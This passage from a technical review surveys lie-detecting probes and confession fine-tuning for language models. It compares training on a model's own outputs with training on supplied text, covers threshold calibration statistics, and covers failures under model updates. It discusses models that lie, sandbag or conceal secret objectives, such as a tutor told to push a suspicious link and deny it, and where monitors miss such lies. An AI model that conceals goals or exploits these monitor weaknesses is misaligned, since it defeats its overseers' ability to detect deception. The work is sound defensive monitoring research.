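Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, did change the author. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, the collection of ready-made true and false answers, and tested them on lies that Mistral-Small-3.1-24B had told itself. The test lies come from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies by four open models. (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses three of its datasets to study how much data an auditor needs.)

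The table shows the AUROC of their linear probe at two depths in the model. The last column gives the best score of a probe that was trained on examples from the test dataset itself and reads the model's activations after a follow-up question.

| Kind of lie | One-fifth of the way through | Two-thirds of the way through | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be something it is not | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
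| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude from the last row that the model represents false denials of hazardous knowledge in the opposite way from direct fabrications. There may be a simpler explanation. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined the same kind of lie in Llama-3.3-70B, where a standard probe had scored 0.12. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without using activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916.

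For a yes-or-no rule, the AUROC is (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2. The rule catches 125 of the 139 lies, a TPR of 90%, so an AUROC of 0.916 implies an FPR of about 7%, meaning that few honest replies were denials. A probe that has learned to treat denials as honest would score 1 − 0.916 = 0.084, which is close to 0.12. The probe may therefore be responding to the wording, and the model may represent both kinds of lie the same way. If Mistral's lies are mostly denials too, this would also make the 0.95 in the table less impressive.

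To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues used only Llama's replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They scored these replies with directions from the model's own role-play, computed by subtracting its average activations as honest characters from its average activations as deceptive ones. The main role-play directions did no better than random ones.

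A direction built from text the researchers supplied did better. They chose 60 general questions the model could answer and 60 nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After each question, they inserted the same denial as the model's reply, then subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third.

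In this case, text that the model had not chosen to write revealed something that its own role-play did not. The comparison doesn't isolate authorship, because the two methods also measure different things. The supplied denials were designed to detect whether the model knows an answer, and this kind of denial is a lie when the model does know. The denials also shared their format and wording with the test. On three of the four models, the role-play directions transferred better across the whole benchmark than probes trained on a single dataset.

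None of these detectors is ready for use at a strict threshold. With the false positive rate set at 1% within each dataset, the best of the six that Al Zami and colleagues tested this way caught at most 47% of the lies on any model. Hollinsworth and colleagues had a similar problem when they used lie detectors to help label training data. The false positive rate could rise to impractical levels if the detector came from a different dataset.

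Training on several kinds of lie seems to help mainly with those kinds. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B trained on five types of truth transferred well among those types but missed sycophantic lies. Probes trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, including the sycophantic lies. When Moustafa and colleagues tested on kinds of lie missing from the training data, a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best training set.

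Matching a probe to a particular kind of deception is not a simple solution either. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tried this for 16 kinds, and the matching probe was among the three best for its kind in only 8.

### Keeping only some directions

When a probe fails on a new kind of lie, the activations it reads may still contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to improve transfer by limiting which directions in activation space the probe can use (*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, ICML workshop paper).

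They trained probes on role-playing lies, using activations from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A standard technique called principal component analysis finds the direction u_1 along which these activations vary most, then the direction u_2 at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Yoo and Skapars kept the first 100 directions, or components. A probe limited to a set S of them computes

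p = sigmoid(Σ_{i in S} w_i (u_i · h) + b),

so it ignores everything in the activations that lies outside the chosen components.

They compared two ways of choosing S. The first used labelled examples of the new kind of lie and added components one at a time, each time picking whichever most improved the AUROC on those examples. The second used no examples of the new kind. Instead, GPT-5-mini was shown the role-playing examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the contrast, and rated how likely that contrast was to help detect other kinds of deception. In both cases, the probe's weights came only from the role-playing data.

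| New kind of lie | All activations | Components chosen by GPT-5-mini | Components chosen with labelled examples | Probe trained on the new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trader's report to a manager | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

With labelled examples, 14 or 15 components were enough to come close to a probe trained directly on the new kind of lie. So the activations contain directions that work for both kinds, but ordinary training on role-playing doesn't find them. The components that the ordinary probe relied on most transferred no better than the full activations. GPT-5-mini described one of the components that did transfer as contrasting denying or deflecting with giving details.

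The method that needs no examples of the new kind is more useful in practice, but its results are uneven. It closed 78% of the gap to the best choice of components for the trader's report and 25% for sandbagging. At an FPR of 1%, the probe would catch about 26% of the false reports and 4% of the sandbagging, according to the bell-curve formula. The ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on a third test, in which the trader confirms its earlier lie, so there was little room to improve.

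The sandbagging results also show how easily such comparisons can change. The ordinary probe scored 0.606 here but 0.157 in the test on five smaller models, for the same model and the same two types of data. The two tests used different numbers of replies, and the other test used activations from about a quarter of the way through the model instead of halfway. Depth alone can reverse a ranking. For wrong answers to hazardous questions, Moustafa and colleagues reported a score of 0.64 at one depth and 0.31 at another. A developer without examples of the new kind of lie has no reliable way to choose the depth.

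### The missing comparison

Hopkins and colleagues' experiment shows that training a detector on a model's own lies was not enough to make it generalise. It doesn't show how much using the model's own lies helped, because the researchers didn't train a matching detector on lies from another source. They did add some off-policy examples from existing datasets, but they did so to test whether more varied training data would improve generalisation.

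A matched experiment would train one detector on Gemma's answers and another on a different model's answers, then test both on new kinds of lie told by Gemma. The prompts, kinds of lie, number of examples and judge would be the same for both detectors. If the second detector scored 0.60, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the first, training on Gemma's own text would have helped considerably. If the second also scored between 0.70 and 0.75, who wrote the training text would have made little difference. Al Zami and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kirch and colleagues as evidence that training probes on text the monitored model did not generate does harm.

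The experiment should also preserve the format in which the model told the lie. In Hopkins and colleagues' prompts, the conversation appears as plain text with labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:", or between tags. This puts the model's own words in a different context, which changes the activations. The entropy advantage that Asvin G. and Lindsey found in OLMo-3 also depended at first on the assistant's turn, so a detector applied to a pasted transcript may miss whatever distinguishes a model's own lie from one it reads.

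## Confessions: supplied mistakes taught more than the model's own

Confession training, a related technique, has the matched comparison that the lie-detector experiments lack. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Chaurasia, Tan and Li describe training GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, to admit its wrong answers. The model became much more willing to confess in new situations when it was trained on wrong answers it would never have given. Training on its own mistakes transferred poorly, as did training Anthropic's lie detectors on models' own lies.

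The technique changes the model's weights, and the study evaluates only the model's written output, without using a probe or activations. This study is still the clearest case in which off-policy training data generalised better than on-policy data.

### How the confession training works

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) introduced the technique, called self-report fine-tuning, in *Spilling the Beans*. They had GPT-4.1 write 385 school-level questions, each with a correct and a false answer, and turned them into 770 short conversations. In one pair, the user asks for the term for cell death due to injury or disease, and the assistant answers "necrosis" (correct) in one copy and "apoptosis" (incorrect) in the other. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant answers honestly.

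The fine-tuning covers both of the assistant's replies, so the model learns to give false answers about half the time and to admit them when asked.

The fine-tuning is meant to make a model confess to more serious things. In one test, the model acts as a tutor with secret instructions to steer the user to a suspicious website and to deny having any such objective. An auditor then asks it whether it has hidden goals. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden objective when asked directly on four tasks of this kind, for an F1 of 0. After fine-tuning on 770 examples, none of which contained a hidden objective, its F1 was 0.98, with false confessions in at most 1% of cases.

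But the model also learned to give false answers. Li and colleagues found that its accuracy fell from 99% to 61% on 400 new questions of the same kind. It did not do significantly worse on three harder benchmarks, although it needed a prompt to reason step by step.

Tan and Li, two of the technique's inventors, worked with Chaurasia on removing this side effect. They proposed training the model on mistakes it already makes, so that it would learn to confess without learning new falsehoods.

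### One set of questions, two kinds of mistake

Chaurasia and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 ten times each question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. They kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. They measured the model's belief in an answer by the share of the ten samples that gave that answer.

Suppose that in ten samples the model answers B, the correct option, six times, C three times, D once and F never. Its belief in C is then 0.3 and its belief in F is 0. The on-policy training set would use C or D as the wrong answer, and the off-policy set would use F. Both sets use the same questions, format and confession wording.

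"Never" here means not in ten samples. A model that gives an answer 10% of the time has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of not giving it in ten attempts, so a few of the supplied mistakes may be ones that GPT-4.1 would occasionally make. That would make the two sets more alike, and the measured effect of the source would be smaller than the real one.

The researchers built each pair of training sets in two formats. Each multiple-choice set had 1,188 examples from 594 questions, and each free-form set had 976 examples from 488 questions. They also trained a reference version on all ten sampled answers to each question, but it is less useful for comparison because it had four to five times as many examples.

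### More confessions and more errors

The first test put the model under pressure to conceal a mistake. The researchers supplied an answer to an exam question as the model's own, correct in half the cases, and told the model in the system prompt to argue for it and hide any error. Then they asked whether the answer was true. Their measure is

discrimination = share of wrong answers confessed − share of correct answers confessed,

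in percentage points. A model that confesses to 60% of the wrong answers and 12% of the correct ones scores 48. A model that confesses to everything scores 0.

The second test used the tutor with a secret objective, either to promote a link or to get the user's email address. The third test used SimpleQA questions that the untrained GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, and counted how often each version got them wrong.

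| Test | Untrained GPT-4.1 | Trained on its own mistakes | Trained on supplied mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination under pressure to conceal | About 5 | 5 | 48 |
| Admitting a hidden objective | – | Much lower | Close to the maximum F1 |
| Wrong answers to questions the untrained model got right | 9%, or "essentially 0%" | 11% | 48% |

Training on supplied mistakes taught the model more about confessing than training on its own mistakes did. The concealment test has only 100 questions, about 50 with a wrong answer, so each discrimination figure could be off by up to 20 points, but the 43-point gap between the two trained versions is too large for that error to explain. The two versions differed only under the strongest pressure. Even the untrained model confessed readily when it wasn't told to conceal anything, and both trained versions still confessed when told to defend their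 answers.

The concealment test may favour the version trained on supplied mistakes, because the answers in the test were supplied too. The tutoring test is better evidence because the model holds the conversation itself. The gap was larger there, and only the version trained on supplied mistakes reliably revealed its objective in response to open-ended questions.

The drawback was a large rise in factual errors, to 48%. That is close to the share of false answers in the recipe's training data, 50%, which suggests that the model simply learned to answer falsely about half the time. The original recipe from *Spilling the Beans* had a similar effect, raising the error rate to 43%.

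It is less clear how much training on the model's own mistakes raised its error rate, because the post gives two figures for the untrained model. The introduction says "essentially 0%", while the results section says 9%. These could both be right, since the rate is zero by construction on the run that selected the questions, and a second run could give 9% because the model doesn't always repeat a correct answer. Training on the model's own mistakes added 2 percentage points if the starting rate was 9%, or 11 if it was zero. With either starting rate, supplied mistakes added around 40 points or more.

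The researchers used the free-form versions to test for factual errors, so the confession and error figures may come from different pairs of fine-tuned models.

### Two explanations that failed

Chaurasia and colleagues first suspected that the model believes its own mistakes. If it thinks answer C is correct, training it to say "No, that was false" after giving C teaches it to say something it doesn't believe, rather than to be honest.

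Li and colleagues had found support for this idea. They collected very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. When they trained it to disown that answer and stand by the correct one, the transfer to hidden objectives mostly disappeared. When they did the reverse, training it to disown correct answers it didn't believe, much of the transfer came back.

To test whether belief was the problem, Chaurasia and colleagues built two more training sets from the model's own mistakes. The questions were similarly difficult, but the average belief in the wrong answers was 0.13 in one set and 0.65 in the other. If belief was the problem, training on the low-belief set should have worked better. The two sets gave almost equal results at detecting hidden objectives, and both gave far worse results than supplied mistakes.

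This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out. The experiment was small and used only one of the tests. It must also have used harder questions than the main comparison or measured belief differently, because a model that is right at least 40% of the time can't give any wrong answer more than 60% of the time. A belief of 0.13 also isn't the same as knowing that an answer is false. On a hard question, a model may be unsure about every option, whereas it seems to have firmly ruled out an option it never picks. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a belief of exactly zero from the effect of someone else supplying the answer.

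Their second explanation was that the model had learned a narrow reflex to disown whatever it had said. If so, it should reject its own wrong answers but not wrong answers from elsewhere. To test this, they showed both fine-tuned versions wrong answers of each kind and asked whether each answer was correct.

| Wrong answer shown | Rejected after training on its own mistakes | Rejected after training on supplied mistakes |
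|---|---|---|
| One the model gives itself | 47% | 27% |
| One the model never gives | 89% | 89% |

The prediction failed, because the version trained on its own mistakes rejected foreign answers just as often as the other version. It had learned from its training data, since it disowned its own mistakes more readily, but this didn't carry over to hidden objectives.

However, the 89% may have little to do with the training. The untrained GPT-4.1 already admitted supplied errors almost every time in Li and colleagues' tests on easy questions. The researchers left the untrained model out of this comparison because they couldn't reliably classify its replies, so the comparison has no baseline for judging whether either kind of training changed how the model treats answers it didn't write.

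They now hypothesize that reporting transfers when it agrees with the model's beliefs. This fits the experiment on very hard questions but fits their first test less well. Confessing to a weakly held mistake agrees better with the model's beliefs than confessing to a strongly held one, yet it transferred no better.

### Why the supplied mistakes may have worked

Another explanation is that the damage is part of what makes the training work. Before training, GPT-4.1 almost always admits supplied errors on simple questions, so there is little dishonesty to correct. When Li and colleagues trained it only to give the false answers, without the confessions, its accuracy in reporting whether an answer was true fell from 99% to 72%. Confession training then has a fault to repair, and the repair may be what generalises.

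They also tried the opposite, keeping the supplied mistakes in the conversation but training the model only on the confessions, so it never learned to give the false answers. Accuracy on new questions stayed at 95%, but the model no longer revealed the content of any hidden objective. Detection also fell sharply on two of the four tasks. Adding an instruction to answer falsely restored part of the effect.

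The supplied answers were off-policy when training began, but the model soon learned to produce false answers of its own. Li and colleagues therefore call the mistakes in their successful recipe on-policy, while Chaurasia and colleagues call nearly the same recipe off-policy. They disagree less than their terms suggest, because Li's term describes the model after training and Chaurasia's describes where the answers came from.

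If this explanation is right, a model's own text should work well when it contains lies, which give the training much more to correct than honest mistakes on exam questions do. Wang and colleagues' 2025 comparison of honesty techniques provides some evidence for this. They trained models to report honestly on replies the models had written themselves, and the average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52% across five settings outside the training data.

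The evidence on system prompts is mixed. Prompting the model during training to admit factual errors reduced the transfer, as expected if the prompt left training less to change. By the same reasoning, prompting it to insist on its answers should have increased the transfer, but this improved results on only one of the four tasks.

Two other possible explanations are less favorable to the technique. The first is that training made the model less obedient to system prompts. In these tests, the system prompt tells the model to conceal, so a model that follows system prompts less closely will confess more often without being any more honest. Li and colleagues found that when system instructions conflicted with the user's, training on false answers reduced compliance with the system instructions from 72% to 61%. They think this contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.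 Chaurasia and colleagues don't report a similar test for their two versions.

The second is errors in the exam's answer key. If the key is wrong and the model is right, the model's correct answer enters the on-policy set as a "mistake", and training teaches the model to disown it. Supplied answers carry less of this risk because the model never picks them. Li and colleagues found that flipping 10% of the confessions weakened the transfer, so even a modest number of such cases could matter, but nobody has checked how many there were.

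Chaurasia and colleagues call first for replication, because their results come from one model, GPT-4.1, and largely from one random seed. They also couldn't examine the model's activations to see what either kind of training had changed, because OpenAI doesn't release its weights.

### Keeping the confessions without the errors

A developer couldn't release a model that gives false answers to nearly half the questions it used to get right. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the technique is suitable only for auditing when the mistakes are supplied. For an audit, the developer would leave the original model in service and train a copy to answer questions about the original's transcripts.

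When Li and colleagues tested this arrangement, the F1 for detecting hidden objectives fell from 0.98 to 0.90 on one question and from 0.96 to 0.93 on another. The copy was more easily misled when the transcript's instructions included an innocent cover story, but it still did far better than the untrained model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest persona in a LoRA adapter that stays off while the main model writes, so training the persona can't affect the model's ordinary answers.

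### Supplied text in training, free answers in testing

These results don't make supplied text a safe choice for training a probe. The supplied mistakes may have worked because GPT-4.1 learned to make them, and a probe can't benefit that way because training it doesn't change the model.

The study also gives a good reason to test a model on its own answers. When Li and colleagues supplied the answers, their fine-tuned model was right 96% of the time about whether they were true, almost as often as before training. A developer who ran only this test would have missed the fall in accuracy from 99% to 61% when the model judged its own answers.

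The same applies to probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted a linear lie detector to answers written by frontier models. Its AUROC was the highest of the combinations they tried when they used it on more answers from frontier models, but lower on answers from the model they were training. About as many lies went undetected when they used the model's own answers for both the detector and the training as when they used other models' answers for both. They recommend fitting the detector to the model's own answers whenever the model trains on its own answers.

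## How to calibrate and test a probe on a model's own outputs

Whatever text a developer trains a probe on, the final test should use text that the monitored model wrote itself, in the setting where the probe will run. For the laptop chatbot, the procedure has six steps:

1. Sample replies with the system prompt, product sheets, tools and sampling settings that customers will get, and record the activations as the chatbot writes.
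2. Have reviewers label the replies without seeing the probe's scores.
3. Divide the replies into parts, so that no task or family of prompts appears in more than one part.
4. Choose the threshold on one part.
5. Run the probe once on a part that has influenced no earlier decision, and report the result with its uncertainty.
6. Repeat the procedure when the model, its system prompt or its tools change.

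*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies a strict version of this to probes on agents, freezing every choice before the next step begins.

### Sampling, labelling and splitting

A threshold can fail when the prompts change, even if the model stays the same. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set a linear probe on Llama-2 to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, but the probe then flagged about 20% of harmless prompts from real users. This probe screens prompts for jailbreaks, but a probe on replies faces the same risk because unusual prompts also lead to unusual replies. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports smaller changes for a probe related to memorised text. About 10% of positions in general text exceeded its threshold, compared with 3.8% in number-heavy answers and 12.7% in chat instructions.

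Reviewers should not see the probe's scores, and they should not read only the replies it flags. Suppose 10,000 replies contain 20 lies, and the probe flags 100 replies, including 8 of the lies. A reviewer who reads only those 100 will see no missed lies, even though the probe's TPR is 40%. If the developer can't label everything, reviewers can read all the flagged replies and a random tenth of the rest, counting each lie found in that tenth as ten. The resulting estimate of missed lies is right on average but very noisy, because the sample will contain only about one of the 12. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a lie, so at least two should label some of the same replies.

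A random split puts replies to the same kinds of prompts in every part, so it can hide a serious failure on new kinds. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that compares texts instead of reading activations. At the chosen threshold, it raised no false alarms on 192 calibration replies for either of two models. On new request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. Zero false alarms in 192 replies supports a claim that the rate is below 1.6% only for requests of the same kind.

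Overlap between the parts can also go unnoticed. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in a published test set for predicting refusals also appeared in its training set. Removing them only changed the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.94, but a developer can't know in advance that the effect will be so small.

### How many benign outputs a threshold needs

If the true FPR is 1%, the chance that n independent benign outputs raise no false alarm is 0.99^n. This falls below 5% at n = 299. A developer who sees no false alarms in about 300 benign outputs can therefore claim an FPR below 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the number needed is

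n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α),

where α is the claimed limit and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For a limit of 5%, it is 59.

Gao uses the same reasoning to choose the threshold. With 299 benign outputs, the developer sets it at the highest benign score and flags only outputs that score above it. With 473, the developer can use the second-highest score, and with 3,000, the 21st-highest. The extra data improves detection because the developer can set a less cautious threshold. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.916, the bell-curve formula gives a typical TPR of about 22% with 299 benign outputs and 31% with 3,000, compared with 35% at an FPR of exactly 1%.

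Only the highest-scoring of the 3,000 outputs affect the threshold, so reviewers can label just the top 50 or so, mixed with some low-scoring replies to keep them from guessing the scores. This check is necessary because even a few unnoticed lies near the top would push the threshold too high.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a different guarantee for thresholds set on m safe examples. If a share q of these examples may exceed the threshold, then with probability 1 − δ the true FPR is at most

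q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

With q = 1%, δ = 5% and m = 300, the bound is 8.8%, which is too loose to be useful. The inequality behind it holds for every possible threshold at once, and reducing the added term to one percentage point takes about 18,000 examples.

The untouched part should also be large. With 300 benign outputs, a claim that the FPR is "below 1%" requires zero false alarms, and a probe with a true FPR of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of achieving that. With 3,000 outputs, the claim can be supported with up to 20 false alarms, and the same probe stays within that limit about 92% of the time.

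The cases in these calculations must be independent. Turns from the same trajectory are not independent, and neither are repeated attempts at the same task. In one of Gao's tests, on web browser agents, the calibration data contained only 23 independent harmless task templates, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit on the FPR. He therefore set no threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.87. Reporting an FPR of zero would have been misleading, because a probe that never raises an alarm also has an FPR of zero.

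Even with enough calibration cases, the false positive rate (FPR) can miss its target if the test tasks differ from the calibration tasks. Gao also tested probes that predict whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent will carry out an instruction planted in a tool result it has just read. He set the thresholds on 100 harmless cases to keep the FPR below 10%, but on 75 new ones the FPR was 18.7% for the main activation probe and 20.0% for a version that also used the text. If the new cases came from the same distribution as the calibration cases, an FPR of at least 18.7% would occur less than 0.2% of the time. Another probe in this test had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts, but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the threshold set for a 5% FPR.

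### How many positives a detection rate needs

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a detection rate. If the probe catches a share p of n positives, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 21 of 37 positives (57%) at its 2% setting, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 71%. If it had caught 10 of 18, the interval would be 34% to 75%. Narrowing the interval to about five points on either side would take roughly 385 positives, or about 385,000 conversations if the chatbot lies in one of every thousand.

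An average can also hide a kind of attack or lie that the probe almost always misses. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset their thresholds on real users' prompts, they found jailbreak families with a high AUROC but a low TPR. They recommend reporting each family's TPR at a fixed low FPR. Each family's interval will be wider than the overall interval.

### Shifted scores and lost rankings

When a probe does badly on the model's own outputs, the developer has to find out whether it still ranks positives above benign outputs. If it does, the scores have shifted and a new threshold will fix the problem; otherwise, the probe needs new training data or new features.

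In the earlier bell-curve example, positives average 1.95 standard deviations above benign outputs, and a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the benign average gives a TPR of 35% at an FPR of 1%. If every score rises by half a standard deviation, the old threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new benign average, and the FPR rises to 3.4%.

| Change on the model's own outputs | AUROC | FPR at old threshold | TPR at old threshold | TPR after resetting the FPR to 1% |
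|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1% | 35% | 35% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.92 | 3.4% | 55% | 35% |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 19% | 35% |
| Positives move closer to benign outputs, from 1.95 above to 1 above | 0.76 | 1% | 9% | 9% |

A developer who checks only the false alarm rate will miss the shift in the last row, because that rate hasn't changed, and one who checks only the AUROC will miss both shifts. The second row may even look like an improvement, since the probe catches more lies at the old threshold, but only because it flags more outputs of every kind.

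In practice, scores usually don't all shift by the same amount. If the benign scores rise by 0.5 on average and also spread out by 20%, the FPR becomes 6.4%, rather than the 3.4% that the shift alone would cause. Subtracting the average shift from every score would still leave the FPR too high, so setting the threshold directly on the new scores is safer.

### When the model changes

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how the false positive rate changes when a developer updates the model but keeps the probe and its threshold. They trained probes to flag harmful prompts, set each threshold for a false positive rate of 1%, and applied both unchanged to newer versions of the models. Across 16 public updates, the rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

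Replacing Mistral-7B's base model with its instruction-tuned version raised the FPR the most, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, though this was its largest change in any of the 18 comparisons. An update from one instruction-tuned Mistral model to the next instead cut the probe's TPR from 74% to 37%, with almost no change in AUROC. But four later training steps on models that were already instruction-tuned changed the FPR by less than a quarter.

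In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report a reset, setting a new threshold on 1,000 stored benign prompts returned the average FPR to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%. In the Mistral case with the largest rise, the TPR fell from 40% before the update to 35% after the reset, so the probe had also become slightly worse at detecting harmful prompts.

The change in the average score usually did not explain the change in false positive rate by itself. In 120 layer-by-layer comparisons where the false positive rate changed substantially, the change in the average predicted it to within a factor of 1.5 in only 32. Predictions that also included the change in the spread of scores were that close in 103.

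The developer can detect most of these failures by running the stored benign prompts through the new model and counting the alarms. This method identified 94% of the cases where the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC identified 2%. The alarm count also wrongly flagged 11% of the other cases.

This repair works with stored data because the probes read users' prompts, which stay valid when the model changes. If a probe reads replies instead, the developer can keep the prompts but must have the updated model answer them again and then check the labels, since the new model may lie where the old one was honest.

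### Why reweighting foreign text fails

Importance weighting tries to make training or calibration text from another author stand in for the model's own. Each text x gets the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x),

the ratio of the probability that the target model would write it to the probability that the source model would. Texts typical of the target then count for more. A developer can compute the target model's probability by teacher forcing.

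The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences between the two models multiply as the text gets longer. If their log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token, the ratio of their probabilities for a five-token reply is e^0.5, or about 1.6, which is harmless. For a 200-token reply, the ratio is e^20, or about 5 × 10^8.

The effective sample size shows how much data is left after weighting:

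n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

If one of 1,000 replies has a weight of 5 × 10^8 and the rest have a weight of 1, n_eff is almost exactly 1, so the developer is effectively using only one of the 1,000 labels. Capping the weights keeps more of the data, but then the weighted sample no longer represents the target model's text.

The method also requires the source model's probabilities, which closed models often don't provide and which don't exist for human-written text. Even perfect weights change only how much each text counts, so they can't convert the activations of a model reading a lie into those of a model telling one.

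Weighting by coarse features is more practical. If 60% of customers' questions are about warranties but only 20% of the calibration replies are, each warranty reply gets a weight of 3 and every other reply a weight of 0.5. These weights correct the mix of topics without discarding most of the data, but they don't correct for differences in style within a topic.

### When positives are rare

If the chatbot rarely lies, the developer can prompt it to lie more often, use only benign replies, mix in text the chatbot did not write, or keep the old probe and train a small classifier on its scores. These options solve different problems and can be combined.

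Pressuring or instructing the model to lie produces enough lies to train the probe and make a first estimate of its true positive rate (TPR). The honest replies should come from the same prompts, or the probe may learn to detect the pressure instead of the lies. I would save most of the few spontaneous lies for the final test, since no other data can measure how well the probe detects them.

A probe's threshold can be set using only benign replies, which ordinary use supplies in plenty. But this controls only false alarms. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* notes that its own guarantee likewise places no limit on the share of unsafe cases that the detector misses.

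Adding a few examples of the model's own outputs can improve a probe trained on text by others, as 32 labelled samples did for McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes. The ratio of positive to benign examples should be the same in each source, so that the probe can't predict the label from who wrote the text.

For some behaviours, training a probe on text the model did not write may work nearly as well as training it on the model's own. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's reasoning whether its final response would be harmful. They compared probes trained on ready-made examples inserted into a fixed template with probes trained on the model's own reasoning, labelled by what the model went on to write. When the probes took the maximum over tokens, AUROC with the template examples was at most 0.03 lower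 on five Llama and Qwen models, but 0.10 and 0.12 lower on two Gemma 4 models. Averaging over tokens removed most of the gap on the Gemma models, so the loss in performance depended partly on the design of the probe.

**A small classifier on top of a fixed probe.** In the same work, Chrabąszcz and colleagues recorded the probe's score at every token as the model read the prompt and reasoned. They then trained a small classifier on features of these scores, such as the average, the trend and the final score. To adapt to a new dataset, they retrained only the classifier.

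| Detector | Lowest AUROC on Aegis, seven models | Highest AUROC on Aegis, seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, trained on WildGuardMix | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Same probe, classifier trained on WildGuardMix | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Same probe, classifier trained on Aegis | 0.85 | 0.93 |

WildGuardMix and Aegis are both collections of harmful and harmless prompts. A new threshold could not have produced this improvement, because it would not change how the responses are ranked. The classifier can change the ranking because it uses many scores from each response. For example, it can learn that a score that is high only at the start matters less than one that stays high.

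The adaptation lowered performance on WildGuardMix's own test set, where the classifiers trained on Aegis had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.11 lower than those trained on WildGuardMix. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used Aegis's training set rather than a few dozen examples, and a developer with a labeled set that large could train a new probe instead. The labels also came from another classifier.

### How many transcripts, and how much access

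A developer can record activations from any layer, but an outside auditor may have to choose between asking for more transcripts and for access to activations. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November 2026, compares these options for lie detection. It used replies from four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The system prompt told the model either to be truthful or to deceive the user about simple statements. The training and test sets shared no statements.

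| Transcripts for training | AUROC without hidden layers | AUROC with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

On average, training on 100 transcripts with one layer of activations worked slightly better than training on 3,000 without any. The layer closest to the output gave almost all the benefit, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035 when trained on 3,000 transcripts. Mistral was an exception, since deeper layers kept helping and more transcripts could make up for the lack of activations.

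These results hold for lies of the same kind as those in training. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on instructed lies but only 0.67 on other kinds, such as denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions. As more transcripts of instructed lies were added, performance on instructed lies kept improving, but performance on other kinds held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined slightly. After a few hundred transcripts, an auditor would probably do better to collect different kinds of lie.

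The study's contour plots call for some caution because they show the best test-set result from 64 runs for each combination of resources. If the results were independent and normally distributed, the best would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. A developer who picks a probe this way needs a separate test set, not used to choose the probe, to measure how good it is.

### What each test set permits a developer to claim

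Gao distinguishes three levels of claim. First, if a probe ranks held-out cases well, the activations contain relevant information. Second, if it also beats a capable classifier that sees only the text available at the same moment, the activations have some predictive value beyond that classifier. Third, to claim that the probe works as an alarm, the developer needs a threshold fixed in advance, its false and true positive rates on new cases, enough positive cases, and evidence that the calibration data resemble actual use. Two of Gao's four settings reached the second level, and none reached the third.

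The source of the test text places a separate limit on the claim, however good the statistics are.

| Test text | What a good result supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign text | The probe separates the two classes when the model reads text of this kind | Whether it works on anything the model writes |
| Elicited text by the model | The probe detects the behaviour when these prompts produce it | Whether it detects the behaviour without such prompts, and how often it raises false alarms in ordinary use |
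| Spontaneous text by the model | The probe has the measured TPR and FPR in this setting, within the stated intervals | Whether the rates hold for another version of the model, new tasks or new kinds of the behaviour |

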